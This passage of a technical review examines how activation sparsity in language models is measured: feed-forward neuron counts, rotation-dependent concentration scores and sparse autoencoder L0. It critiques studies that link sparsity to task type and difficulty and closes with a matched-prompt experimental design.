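Massive activations can also affect feed-forward neurons, because they seem to originate in the feed-forward layers. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) traces their first appearance to an early feed-forward block. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, find that a single coordinate of that layer's input controls them. When this coordinate is extreme enough, the layer's output approaches a mixture of a few columns of W_down, so a few neurons dominate h on those tokens. A very high concentration score in such a layer may therefore be unrelated to the task.

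Researchers can check this by recomputing the score without the largest few coordinates, or with every activation capped at a fixed percentile. A capped score fails the Bill Gates criterion, which requires the score to keep rising as one entry grows. That requirement is a good reason to drop the criterion for vectors with massive activations.

### Dependence on the coordinate system

Concentration also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Its length is unchanged, but its Hoyer score falls from 1 to 0. Pastor and colleagues include this dependence in their definition, which describes how compact a signal is in a chosen set of coordinates.

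For feed-forward neurons, the model fixes the coordinates. ReLU or SiLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the vector before that step would generally change the model's output. The neurons can be reordered, but this doesn't affect the scores.

The hidden state has no such step. Attention and feed-forward layers read it through matrices, so rotating every hidden state and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the model's predictions unchanged. (In models that normalise only by the vector's length, the learned scale for each coordinate can be absorbed into the next matrix before the rotation.) Yet the last hidden state's Hoyer, Gini and top-k energy scores could change greatly, and its L0 and thresholded L0 would change too.

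In practice, training seems to affect the coordinates differently, since massive activations occur in only one or two of them. A difference in concentration between two tasks can therefore be real and repeatable when measured in the same model and coordinates. But it doesn't show that the model represents one task with fewer features, because a feature may be a direction that combines many coordinates.

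Any measure of concentration in a single vector can change under rotation, because a rotation can turn any vector into any other of the same length. Avoiding this requires many vectors. The matrix version of effective rank, computed on the last hidden states from many inputs, stays the same after any rotation. It measures how varied a task's hidden states are as a group, so a task could score low even if all its vectors were dense.

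## Counting sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons

If a concept can be a direction that combines many neurons, the number of active neurons may be a poor guide to the number of concepts in use. For example, in a layer of three neurons, French text might add (1, 1, 0) to the activations, Python code (0, 1, 1) and legal language (1, 0, 1). A French contract would then activate all three neurons with or without a line of Python in it, so L0 would be 3 whether the text contained two of these concepts or all three.

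Each neuron in this layer also responds to two unrelated things. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* notes that many real neurons also respond to unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction nearly at right angles to the others. Researchers therefore try to learn these directions from data, usually with a sparse autoencoder, and count the active ones.

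### Encode, zero, decode

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a language model's activations as a sum of a few learned features. It works on one place in the model, often the hidden state. For an activation vector x, it takes three steps:

1. Encode: compute p = W_enc(x − b) + c, which has one entry per feature and usually far more entries than x.
2. Zero: set most entries of p to zero, which leaves a sparse vector a.
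3. Decode: compute x̂ = W_dec a + b, an approximation of x.

Training adjusts the matrices and the constant vectors b and c to bring x̂ close to x. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the matching entry of a is that feature's activation. The autoencoder's L0 is the number of non-zero entries in a, averaged over tokens.

Unlike the L0 of the hidden state, this count doesn't depend on the model's coordinates. If we rotate every hidden state and rotate the autoencoder's matrices to match, a stays the same. But the count does depend on how the autoencoder was designed and trained.

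### How training settles the count

The rule in the second step determines what L0 can reveal. Suppose an autoencoder with four features computes p = (3, −1, 0.2, 1) for one token and p = (3, 2.5, 1.2, 2.2) for another:

| Rule | Active on token 1 | Active on token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU: keep positive entries | 3 | 4 |
| TopK: keep the 2 largest | 2 | 2 |
| Batch-wise TopK: keep the 4 largest across both tokens | 1 | 3 |
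| JumpReLU: keep entries above 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

TopK gives the same feature count on every token, so, like top-k for neurons, it can't show that one task engages more features than another. If a token needs more than k features, the only possible sign is a larger reconstruction error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) adopted TopK in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* partly because it let them set L0 directly, without tuning a penalty.

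ReLU autoencoders usually have an L1 penalty, and the count can vary between tokens:

training loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i a_i

In the simplest case, where the features have unit length and lie at right angles, a feature with strength m and activation a adds (m − a)² + λa to the loss. This term is smallest at a = m − λ/2, or at a = 0 if m is below λ/2, so λ/2 acts as a cut-off. With λ = 1, features of strength 3, 2 and 0.4 get activations of 2.5, 1.5 and 0, so two are active. With λ = 5, only the feature of strength 3 is active. The penalty also makes every nonzero activation λ/2 smaller than the feature's strength, a bias known as shrinkage.

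Rajamanoharan and colleagues reduced this bias with a gated autoencoder, which uses separate calculations for whether a feature is active and how strong it is. It needed about half as many active features as a standard autoencoder for comparable reconstruction. Both were applied to the same language model, so about half of the standard autoencoder's count was due to its design.

JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, and a penalty controls the overall number of active features. BatchTopK keeps the largest b × k activations across a batch of b tokens, so individual tokens can have more or fewer than k active features. After training, researchers normally replace the batch rule with a single fixed threshold. This matters for comparing tasks, because under the batch rule a batch of only arithmetic and a batch of only translation would both average k active features per token.

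With all of these variable methods, the trainer still sets the average. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) describes a controller that raises or lowers the penalty during training until L0 reaches a chosen target. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) compares eight kinds of autoencoder on OthelloGPT, a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. At their default settings, L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808. When the autoencoders were matched on L0, their scores for rebuilding the board from the active features still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, where 1 is perfect.

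The autoencoder in *SoftSAE* (2026) learns how many features to use for each input, so the trainer only partly controls the count. This number correlates closely with the input's visual or textual complexity. That is some evidence that a variable count can be informative, though an input could be complex because it has more objects or rarer words, which need not require more reasoning.

### Early measures of feature sparsity

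Before sparse autoencoders became common, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, asked how to measure the number of features in use. They used sparse coding, which also learns a set of directions but finds the best coefficients for each activation vector by optimisation, without an encoder. They compared four measures:

- the average number of non-zero coefficients
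- the final training loss, which combines reconstruction error with an L1 penalty
- the sum of the coefficients divided by the largest one
- the final loss divided by λ times the largest coefficient, called the normalised loss

For coefficients (2, 2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the non-zero count is 5, but the third measure is 4.3/2 = 2.15, close to the number of strong features. The normalised loss equals the third measure if reconstruction is perfect and is higher otherwise, because it also includes the reconstruction error.

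Deng and colleagues tested the measures on synthetic vectors built from a known number of features. The non-zero count was too high. The third and fourth measures were close to the true number when it was below about 20, then levelled off, so they could not distinguish larger numbers. The raw loss changes with the scale of the activations, so it could not be compared with the true number. They also warn that the measures may fail when there are far more features than dimensions, as superposition may produce, because the data then start to resemble random noise.

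Deng and colleagues then applied the normalised loss to four small BERT models reading summaries of Wikipedia articles. The vectors entering the first block were the sparsest. The number of features in use rose with depth and fell again towards the end. They suggest that the middle layers detect many high-level features and the last ones keep only what is needed for the prediction. But a layer that is hard to reconstruct also gets a higher normalised loss, and so looks less sparse. The pattern is roughly the reverse of what Li and colleagues found in T5, where a larger share of neurons was active in the first and last few layers than in the middle. The models differ, so the findings don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a layer with many active neurons need not have many active features.

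### The wrong L0 gives the wrong features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an autoencoder with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features. Researchers have often treated the choice of L0 as a matter of preference between fewer active features and better reconstruction.

The first experiments used synthetic data, where the true features were known. The smallest had five features, each present 40% of the time, so an average of two were active. The first feature tended to occur together with the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another started from the correct solution, but with its L0 held at 1.8, training moved it away. Its versions of the other four features each absorbed a little of the first. When the first feature tended not to occur with the others, those versions absorbed a negative amount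 of it instead.

For example, suppose concept A occurs alone 40% of the time, A and B occur together 40% of the time, and neither occurs otherwise. Both have strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. If an autoencoder has the correct features for A and B but can use only one per token, it misses one concept whenever both occur, so its average squared error is 0.4. Replacing the feature for B with one for "A and B together" reduces the error to zero. Training therefore favors the second solution, even though it leaves the autoencoder without a feature for B.

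Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured this effect with 50 true features, of which 11 were active on average. With L0 held at 5, the trained autoencoder had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one with the correct features. Better reconstruction at the same L0 therefore does not prove that the features are better. Every feature was mixed at an L0 of 5. An L0 of 18 also produced mixed features, but many were still correct.

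The correct L0 also depends on the size of the autoencoder. For autoencoders with room for only 25 of the 50 features, the best L0 was around 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. At the opposite extreme, Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every vector with a single active feature, an L0 of 1, by having a separate feature for each possible vector. Those features would reveal nothing. Even a correctly set L0 is therefore relative to one dictionary of features and does not measure the number of concepts in the model.

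In real language models no one knows the true features, so the evidence is less direct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of feature directions, which should be low when features don't mix. In the synthetic data it was lowest at the true L0. In autoencoders with 32,768 features for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Autoencoders with an L0 near 200 also did best on a benchmark of over 100 tasks that test how well a few features predict a label. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, which the researchers think is too low, though they base this on what they call a cursory search.

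They acknowledge that the similarity measure is better at ruling out L0 values that are far too low than at finding the best one. In one Gemma layer, the measure stayed nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values. They tested only a few layers. They also suspect that an L0 of 750 was too high for some features and too low for others. In the synthetic data, JumpReLU's L0 stayed near the true value over a wide range of penalties, so the trainer may influence the average less with JumpReLU than with TopK.

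### With and without chain of thought

Several studies have used sparse autoencoders to compare a model's chain-of-thought reasoning with its direct answers. Two report that reasoning is sparser, but neither establishes that it uses fewer features.

In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025) gave school mathematics problems to two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The models received the problems either alone or after three worked examples. They recorded the hidden state in layer 2 at the final token, and report that activations were sparser with the worked examples, especially in the larger model.

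However, they measured sparsity as the share of the hidden state's coordinates below a small threshold, and these coordinates are neither feed-forward neurons nor autoencoder features. The prompts also differed greatly in length, and the recordings came from the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Chen and colleagues did train autoencoders, but a separate one for each condition, and they don't report feature L0. They counted how many "neurons" each feature involved, and this number was lower with the worked examples. Because the two autoencoders were trained separately, the drop could reflect a difference between their dictionaries.

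In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared two modes of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The model either wrote out its reasoning as usual or had to leave its reasoning section empty and go straight to the solution. They describe the first mode as "sparse" and the second as "diffuse", but each token had 20 active features in both modes because they used TopK autoencoders and lowered k from 200 to 20 early in training.

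Their description rests on the strength of the 20 features with the most total activity in each mode:

| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 9.0 | 11.7 |
| Largest | 75 | 60 |
| Standard deviation | 19 | 17.5 |

The Treves–Rolls measure, calculated from the averages and standard deviations, is about 0.18 with reasoning and 0.31 without it, and lower values mean more concentrated activity. With reasoning, two of the 20 strongest features, with activations of about 75 and 53, account for about 70% of the group's total activity. Activity among the strongest features is therefore more concentrated with reasoning, but this comparison covers only 40 selected features from two dictionaries of 65,536 each.

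Besides the difference in mode, Cheng and colleagues trained one autoencoder on 108 million tokens for four passes and the other on 65 million for three, with different batch sizes. Their final k of 20 is a tenth of the L0 that worked best for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The right value could be lower for a different model and a wider autoencoder, but if 20 is too low, the dominant features may mix several concepts.

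*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) avoids the problem of separate dictionaries by encoding both conditions with one shared autoencoder. Feature 4,416 then means the same thing in both, so researchers can check which features the conditions share as well as how many each uses.

### When a difference can be read

To compare feature L0 between two tasks, a researcher should use the same autoencoder for both, because a difference between separate autoencoders may come from their training. The autoencoder's activation function must also let the number of active features vary, which rules out TopK because it fixes that number. The training text should cover both tasks, since L0 leaves out any feature the autoencoder hasn't learned.

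Reconstruction error also has to be similar on both tasks. Suppose an autoencoder averages 60 active features on arithmetic and 80 on translation. If it leaves 30% of the variation in the hidden state unexplained on arithmetic and 10% on translation, arithmetic may have the lower count only because the autoencoder captured less of the hidden state. If the error is 10% on both, this explanation is much less likely. If arithmetic has both the lower count and the lower error, the true difference is probably at least as large as the measured one.

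Squared error may still miss features that are small but important to the model, so a useful second check is how much the model's predictions worsen when x̂ replaces x. When Gao and colleagues substituted the output of their 16-million-feature autoencoder into GPT-4, its predictions were only about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power, so a count of active features omits whatever GPT-4 gained from the other 90%.

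Repeating the comparison with autoencoders of other sizes and average L0s would show whether the order of the tasks depends on the dictionary. A dictionary with specific features for code might describe a line of Python with one feature where a coarser one would use three. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) shows a similar problem in a related count, the number of features active on at least 90% of a task's examples. Across four tasks and three kinds of autoencoder, this count ranged from 4 to 78, and no kind consistently gave the highest. The researchers considered the raw counts hard to compare, so they looked at which features the tasks shared and used ablation to test what those features contributed.

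## Whether sparsity differs between tasks and with difficulty

In *ProSparse*, Song, Han and colleagues (2024) found that some versions of LLaMA-2 activate far fewer neurons on multiple-choice questions than on encyclopaedia articles, while others activate about the same number on both.

To make models cheaper to run, they converted LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and the smaller MiniCPM-1B from SiLU to ReLU. They replaced the activation function and continued training, then added an L1 penalty on the activations and raised it in stages. Finally, they moved ReLU's cut-off slightly above zero, so that very small gate values also became zero. They measured activation sparsity as the share of exact zeros in h, averaged over layers, on each dataset in their training mixture. The table gives their results in per cent, along with those for ReluLLaMA, an existing ReLU version of LLaMA-2 trained without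 the penalty:

| Dataset | Content | ReluLLaMA 7B | ProSparse 7B | ProSparse 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | encyclopaedia articles | 67.2 | 84.3 | 84.7 |
| Pile | mixed plain text | 67.4 | 85.4 | 85.2 |
| StarCoder | computer code | 66.6 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| Flan | a wide variety of tasks | 67.4 | 91.7 | 85.8 |
| UltraChat | dialogue | 67.9 | 93.7 | 89.9 |
| Unnatural Instructions | machine-written instructions | 66.4 | 93.8 | 91.4 |
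| Super-Natural Instructions | tasks with written instructions | 67.0 | 96.3 | 91.8 |
| PAQ | short factual questions | 67.0 | 97.3 | 85.4 |
| Choice P3 | multiple-choice questions | 67.4 | 98.3 | 91.0 |

The penalised 7B model activates 15.7% of its neurons on Wikipedia, 10.9% on code and 1.7% on multiple-choice questions. Song and colleagues suggest, in what they call an assumption, that the model needs less varied knowledge to continue more formatted text, so fewer neurons activate.

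The tasks themselves are unlikely to require such different numbers of neurons, because ReluLLaMA's sparsity stays between 66.4% and 67.9% on all nine datasets, and Wikipedia and multiple choice differ by only 0.2 points. The penalty probably accounts for much of the larger difference in the other model. Because the penalty is the same on every token, training keeps a neuron active only where its activity reduces prediction error enough to offset the penalty. Multiple-choice texts repeat the same layout and answer labels, so many of their tokens are easy to predict and extra activity on them brings little benefit. Cetin and colleagues' penalised model also had its lowest counts on easily predicted fragments. However, ReluLLaMA was trained separately, so the two models may differ in other relevant ways.

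The pattern existed before the last step raised the cut-off, when the 7B model's sparsity was already 83.3% on Wikipedia and 97.9% on multiple choice. But the order of the datasets changes between models. Short factual questions are among the sparsest texts for the 7B and 13B models, while for the 1B model they are about as sparse as plain text. Song and colleagues trained the 1B model on a different schedule, which ended with a stage that used only instruction data and a weaker penalty. The same questions activate 2.7% of neurons in one model and 14.6% in another, so the share must depend partly on the model.

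### How much sparsity a task tolerates

Critical sparsity, the highest sparsity at which a model keeps 99% of its performance, also varies between tasks. Szatkowski and colleagues measured it on nine benchmarks for four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It was generally higher on tasks where the unmodified model scored higher, but the researchers found no clear trend. Averaged over the benchmarks, critical sparsity for h rose from 50% in the smallest model to 59%, 69% and 74% in the larger ones.

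The researchers give exact figures by task for LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which starts with a sequence of masked tokens and fills them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The table's first column of figures gives the critical sparsity when they zeroed only entries of h. For the second, they also zeroed entries of the feed-forward layer's input, whose coordinates are not neurons.

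| Benchmark | Content | h only | Layer input and h |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | working out what a pronoun refers to | 50.8% | 42.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | school science | 56.5% | 31.7% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 62.5% | 45.9% |
| MBPP | short Python programs | 66.7% | 59.2% |
| MMLU | academic knowledge | 69.5% | 62.7% |
| HellaSwag | choosing a plausible continuation | 71.2% | 67.9% |
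| HumanEval | short Python programs | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| PIQA | physical common sense | 83.3% | 75.7% |

Neither the form of the question nor its difficulty explains this order well. WinoGrande and PIQA both test common sense with two possible answers, but are 32 points apart. GPQA tolerates more zeros than ARC-Challenge, although its questions are much harder. The order also depends on the vector, with WinoGrande tolerating the fewest zeros in the first column and ARC-Challenge the fewest in the second.

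Some of the differences may be noise. HumanEval and MBPP both consist of short Python programming problems, but their figures differ by almost 15 points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a model that solved all of them could lose only one and still keep 99% of its accuracy, and a model that solved fewer than 100 could not lose any. Szatkowski and colleagues also measured sparsity differently across benchmarks, averaging it over generation steps for some and over repeated scoring of fixed answers for others. The table is good evidence that no single sparsity setting suits every benchmark, but it does not reliably show which kinds of task need more neurons.

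### Harder inputs and the last hidden state

The most direct evidence on difficulty comes from Jin and colleagues, who found that harder inputs produce a more concentrated last hidden state. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 billion to 70 billion, using prompts that asked for an answer without written reasoning. For each prompt, they computed the last hidden state's top-k energy (the share of squared activation held by the largest k% of coordinates), Hoyer score and effective rank. They varied difficulty by changing the level of mathematics problems, the number of answer options, the contradictions between the prompt and what the model had learned, and the length of the background text.

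The first mathematics test used MATH-500, which has 500 problems on five difficulty levels. In Qwen2.5-7B, sparsity rose from each level to the next on all three measures, and its correlation with difficulty was above 0.89 in absolute value. This appears to be a correlation between the five level averages. With so few points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, so the coefficient is weaker evidence than it looks. The consistent order is somewhat better evidence, since five values in random order would rise at every step only 1 time in 120. The three measures are closely related, so their agreement adds little.

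The researchers then sampled 10,000 problems from DeepMath-103K, a larger collection with difficulty rated from about 1 to 10. For Qwen2.5-7B they report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷, but with 10,000 problems a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce such a value. A correlation of that size means that difficulty accounts for about 5% of the variation in sparsity. The correlation between difficulty and top-5% energy was 0.13 in the 3B model and 0.27 in the 1.5B model. If both quantities were normally distributed, the harder of two randomly chosen problems would have the higher energy 54% of the time in the 3B model and 59% of the time in the 1.5B model, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

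A weak correlation between individual problems is compatible with a strong one between level averages, because averaging removes most of the noise. If r is the correlation between individual problems and each level has m of them, then in the simplest case

correlation between averages = r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/m)

For r = 0.23 and m = 100, this gives 0.92, so the MATH-500 and DeepMath results could describe the same small effect. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is noisy on single examples and appears at the level of datasets.

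One study added five or ten answer options to questions from MMLU-Pro, which already have ten each. The new options were altered versions of existing wrong ones, for instance with a sign flipped or a unit changed. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last hidden state became sparser with each addition in nearly all of the 14 academic subjects. Four other models showed the same pattern on average.

In the test of contradictions, each question came with either a true statement or an altered one. For example, one altered statement replaced "variable" with "random variable" in a description of a variable in programming. In Qwen2.5-3B, the altered statements raised top-5% energy by about 6 points and the Hoyer score by about 0.04. The result also held in Qwen2.5-32B and in two models of about 70 billion parameters.

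The last test kept the question the same and extended the background text from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. With longer backgrounds, the last hidden states became sparser in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, while sparsity in the middle layers hardly changed.

### What each test controls for

Harder problems are often longer and use rarer words, and either could change the hidden state without any effect of difficulty. The correct answer may matter too, because the model predicts its next token directly from the last hidden state. If "True" and "False" require differently concentrated vectors, two sets of prompts with different answers will differ in sparsity even if they are equally hard. The table shows which tests keep these things fixed:

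| Test | Same question | Same length | Same correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder mathematics problems | no | no | no |
| More answer options | yes | no | yes |
| True or altered statement | yes | nearly | probably not |
| Longer background text | yes | no | yes |
| White or green bananas | yes | yes | yes |

Adding answer options controls well for subject and wording, but it lengthens the prompt. It also gives the model more letters to choose from, so its predictions may be more spread out. Extending the background text cannot separate difficulty from length, because the added length makes the task harder.

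The objection about length doesn't apply to the altered statements, because the two versions differ by only a word or so. But in the prompt that Jin and colleagues list for this test, the model has to judge whether the knowledge is correct and answer "True" or "False". The right answer is presumably "True" for one set and "False" for the other, and this could cause the difference in sparsity.

A smaller test in the paper's appendix avoids the problem. The prompt asks what colour a mango is inside, after a true sentence, such as one saying that bananas are white inside, or a false one, such as one saying that they are green inside. The question, the length and the correct answer are the same in both cases. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average top-5% energy was 57.2% after true sentences and 59.8% after false ones. This is the best controlled of the comparisons, though the effect is less than half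 as large as with the altered statements in Qwen2.5-3B.

The same appendix shows that longer prompts are not always sparser. The shortest prompts, in which the question followed a single unrelated word such as "Promotion", had by far the highest top-5% energy of the four conditions, at 76.0%. A stray word seems unlikely to make a question harder than a false statement does. Jin and colleagues attribute the result to distance from the training data, since a prompt that starts with an isolated word is unusual. Unfamiliarity fits this result better than difficulty does, but the two often occur together in the other tests.

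None of the tests deals with the choice of layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation between difficulty and top-5% energy was 0.27 in the last layer but −0.07 in layer 8, where harder problems gave slightly less concentrated vectors. The researchers chose the last layer partly because the trend was clearest there. That is reasonable for finding a signal, but the result does not describe the whole model. They think the model consolidates its reasoning in the last layer. However, that layer is also the closest to the predicted token, so the sparsity could reflect how certain the model is about that token. Comparing problems with the same predicted token and similar probabilities would help separate these explanations.

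The tests measure the coordinates of the last hidden state rather than counting feed-forward neurons. How concentrated those coordinates are depends on the choice of axes, so the results do not show that a model activates fewer neurons on harder inputs.

### A model trained from scratch

Jin and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial facts, which let them control the training data. Each fact links two entities by a relation, as in "Q5 P3 Q12", and the model has to predict the second entity. Some facts follow from others by rules, such as "if P1 links x to y and P2 links y to z, then P3 links x to z".

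The easy test consisted of facts from the training set. The medium and hard tests consisted of new facts that the model could derive by rules. All prompts had the same form and nearly the same length, and none contained ordinary words, so neither format nor everyday word frequency could explain a difference. The results for the largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, were:

| Training steps | Measure | Easy | Medium | Hard |
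|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | Top-5% energy | 30.28% | 30.54% | 30.84% |
| 2,000 | Top-5% energy | 30.00% | 30.23% | 30.55% |
| 2,500 | Top-5% energy | 29.60% | 29.75% | 30.11% |
| 2,500 | Accuracy | 81% | 63% | 38% |

Harder tests gave sparser vectors at all three points in training, but the differences were only about half a percentage point. Top-5% energy would be about 27.9% for a long vector of normally distributed noise, so even the hard facts produced vectors only slightly more concentrated than noise. The three smaller models showed no consistent order, and Jin and colleagues conclude that the pattern appears only in models with enough capacity and training. Since only one of the four models showed it, ruling out chance would require repeated training runs.

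The hard facts also followed from rules of only one or two reasoning steps, while the medium facts needed at least three. The researchers explain that short rules often allow several valid answers, so the model has more trouble choosing one. In this experiment, sparsity increased with ambiguity or error rate and decreased with the number of steps.

During training, the model's top-5% energy on a fixed set of training facts rose from about 27.5% to a peak of nearly 32% after some 1,300 steps, then fell to about 27.8% by step 5,000. Accuracy rose quickly in the first phase and stayed high in the second. Jin and colleagues interpret this as the model first selecting a few useful features and then spreading its representation over more coordinates as it masters the material. Representations of unfamiliar inputs would not go through the second phase and would stay sparse, which would explain the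 effect of difficulty.

If this explanation is correct, the gap between easy and hard facts should widen as the energy falls. Between steps 1,500 and 2,500, the gap narrowed slightly, from 0.56 to 0.51 points, because the energy fell about as much on hard facts as on easy ones. This result doesn't support the explanation, though it covers only part of the decline and the gap may have widened later.

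The researchers also offer a proof for a simplified model with weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every training step. Let N be the average absolute activation, λ the strength of weight decay, and B an upper limit on all other influences. Leaving out a small smoothing term, they show that early in training

rate of change of N ≤ B − λN

so N must fall whenever it is above B/λ. But they trained their transformers without weight decay. With λ = 0, the inequality allows N to rise, and the proof no longer predicts the first phase. A fall in N would not establish greater concentration anyway, because N depends on the overall scale of the activations. The proof's second phase is also an awkward match for the explanation in words, since the increase in activity comes from examples that the model still predicts poorly, whereas the explanation attributes it to material the model has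 mastered.

### Choosing worked examples by sparsity

Jin and colleagues tested whether sparsity could be useful in practice, by helping to choose the worked examples that go into a prompt:

1. Compute the top-k energy of every candidate example and sort the examples into difficulty levels.
2. For a new question, find the candidates closest to it in meaning.
3. Choose from these the examples whose level matches the question's own.

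With this method, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6% of the 500 problems in MATH-500, compared with 75.2% with Auto-CoT, which selects examples by clustering. The difference is seven problems. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 2.7 points, almost twice the gap. The model answered the same problems with both methods, so the true uncertainty may be smaller, but a gain of this size could still be chance. The second step could also produce a gain by itself. Testing a version that chooses similar examples without using sparsity would show how much the third step contributes.

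### Why sparser and more tolerant are different

Jin and colleagues find that an unmodified model's activations are sparser on harder inputs. Szatkowski and colleagues instead test how many activations a researcher can remove, and find that easier tasks tend to tolerate more removal. Both findings can be true of the same layer because they concern different quantities.

Suppose a layer has ten neurons, and each adds its activation to the score of either the correct answer or a wrong one. On an easy input, all ten neurons have an activation of 1 and support the correct answer, which leads by 10. On a hard input, nine neurons with an activation of 0.6 each support the correct answer and one with an activation of 5 supports the wrong answer, so the correct answer leads by 5.4 − 5 = 0.4.

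| | Easy input | Hard input |
|---|---|---|
| Share of squared activation in the largest neuron | 10% | 89% |
| Neurons that can be zeroed, smallest first, before the answer changes | 9 of 10 | none |

The hard input has the more concentrated activity but tolerates less sparsity. Zeroing a single weak neuron reduces support for the correct answer to 4.8, which is below the support for the wrong answer. Tolerance here depends on the size of the correct answer's lead and on which neurons supply it, and a concentration score measures neither.

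The actual studies differ even more than this example suggests. Szatkowski and colleagues removed feed-forward activations throughout the model and compared whole benchmarks, ranked by the model's accuracy. Jin and colleagues measured a different vector in one layer and mostly compared easier and harder versions of one kind of problem. Song and colleagues counted exact zeros, and that count depends on whether training penalized activity. Finding out how these three measures are related would require computing them in one model on the same inputs.

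### Chain of thought and experts

There is little evidence on whether a model activates fewer neurons per token when it writes out its reasoning (chain of thought). One might expect it to, because writing out the reasoning turns a hard problem into a series of easier predictions. Jin and colleagues restricted their main tests to direct answers because the sparsity patterns were noticeably less stable with chain of thought.

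Szatkowski and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained to reason before answering and one trained to follow instructions. As they zeroed more activations, the reasoning version retained slightly more of its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, improved a little at moderate sparsity. The reasoning version did not have this advantage on general knowledge, because answer length was limited. These results compare how well two separately trained models tolerate zeroed activations, so they do not show how many neurons either version activates.

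A count of active neurons would also need a clear unit, such as neurons per token or total activations per response. Suppose a model activates 900 neurons in a layer when it answers directly with one token. With chain of thought, it writes 200 tokens and activates 600 neurons on each. Reasoning then lowers the count per token by a third but raises the total number of activations from 900 to 120,000. The number of distinct neurons activated at least once probably grows too. Comparing only the final answer token avoids the difference in length, but the written reasoning may already contain the answer. A low count at that token could then reflect copying rather than the activity needed for the reasoning.

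Mixture-of-experts models divide a feed-forward layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and a component called the router selects a few of them for each token. In most such models, the number of experts selected is fixed in advance, so, like a top-k count of neurons, it cannot vary with difficulty. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Szatkowski and colleagues examined, uses 8 of its 128 experts on every token. The number of neurons that matter within each expert can still vary. The critical sparsity inside the experts was higher than in ordinary models and surprisingly stable across tasks.

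A router could instead add experts until their combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 80%. With four experts, it would use two if their probabilities were 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, but three if they were 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The number of experts could then differ between easy and hard inputs, but it would measure how evenly the router spreads probability across experts. Unfamiliar text might make that spread more even when the task is easy, so a study of such a model would need the same controls as a study of neurons.

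### A matched comparison

To attribute a difference in sparsity to the task, a researcher needs prompts that differ in the task and in as little else as possible. One way is to ask two questions about the same text:

*Ana has 14 red pens and 23 blue pens. Ben has 52 pens. How many pens does Ana have in total? Answer:*

*Ana has 14 red pens and 23 blue pens. Ben has 52 pens. How many pens does Ben have in total? Answer:*

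The first question requires addition and the second only requires finding a number. The prompts have the same format and differ in one name, so if both names are single tokens, the prompts also have the same length and every later token has the same position. The remaining differences need to be balanced over many such pairs:

1. Swap the names in half of the pairs, so that each name appears equally often in both tasks. This removes differences in word frequency.
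2. Reverse the order of the two people in half of the pairs, so that the relevant numbers are equally far from the question on average.
3. Choose the numbers so that each correct answer occurs equally often in both tasks. In another pair, for example, Ana could have 31 and 21 pens and Ben 37, which would make 52 the answer to the addition and 37 the answer to the search.
4. Record h in every layer on the tokens after the last name. These are identical in both prompts.
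5. Subtract one count from the other within each pair, at a range of thresholds, and resample whole pairs to find the uncertainty.

The fourth step matters because most language models process text from left to right. They compute the activations on the opening sentences before reaching the question, so these activations are the same for both tasks. If a prompt has 100 of these shared tokens followed by 8 on which addition activates 20% more neurons, the average over the whole prompt will differ by only about 1.5%.

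The difference in sparsity between two wordings of the same question is a useful baseline, and a difference between tasks should be clearly larger. For example, "How many pens does Ana have in total?" and "What number of pens does Ana have altogether?" mean the same thing, so any difference in sparsity between them comes from wording.

Format and length can then vary separately from the task. The researcher can present both questions with and without answer options, and put the same neutral sentences before both to lengthen them. Suppose the activation ratios are:

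| | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 12% | 8% |
| Finding a number | 10% | 6% |

Addition activates 2 percentage points more of the neurons than finding a number does in both formats, and multiple choice activates 4 points fewer than open questions in both tasks. Someone who compared multiple-choice addition (8%) with open questions about finding a number (10%) might conclude that addition needs fewer neurons.

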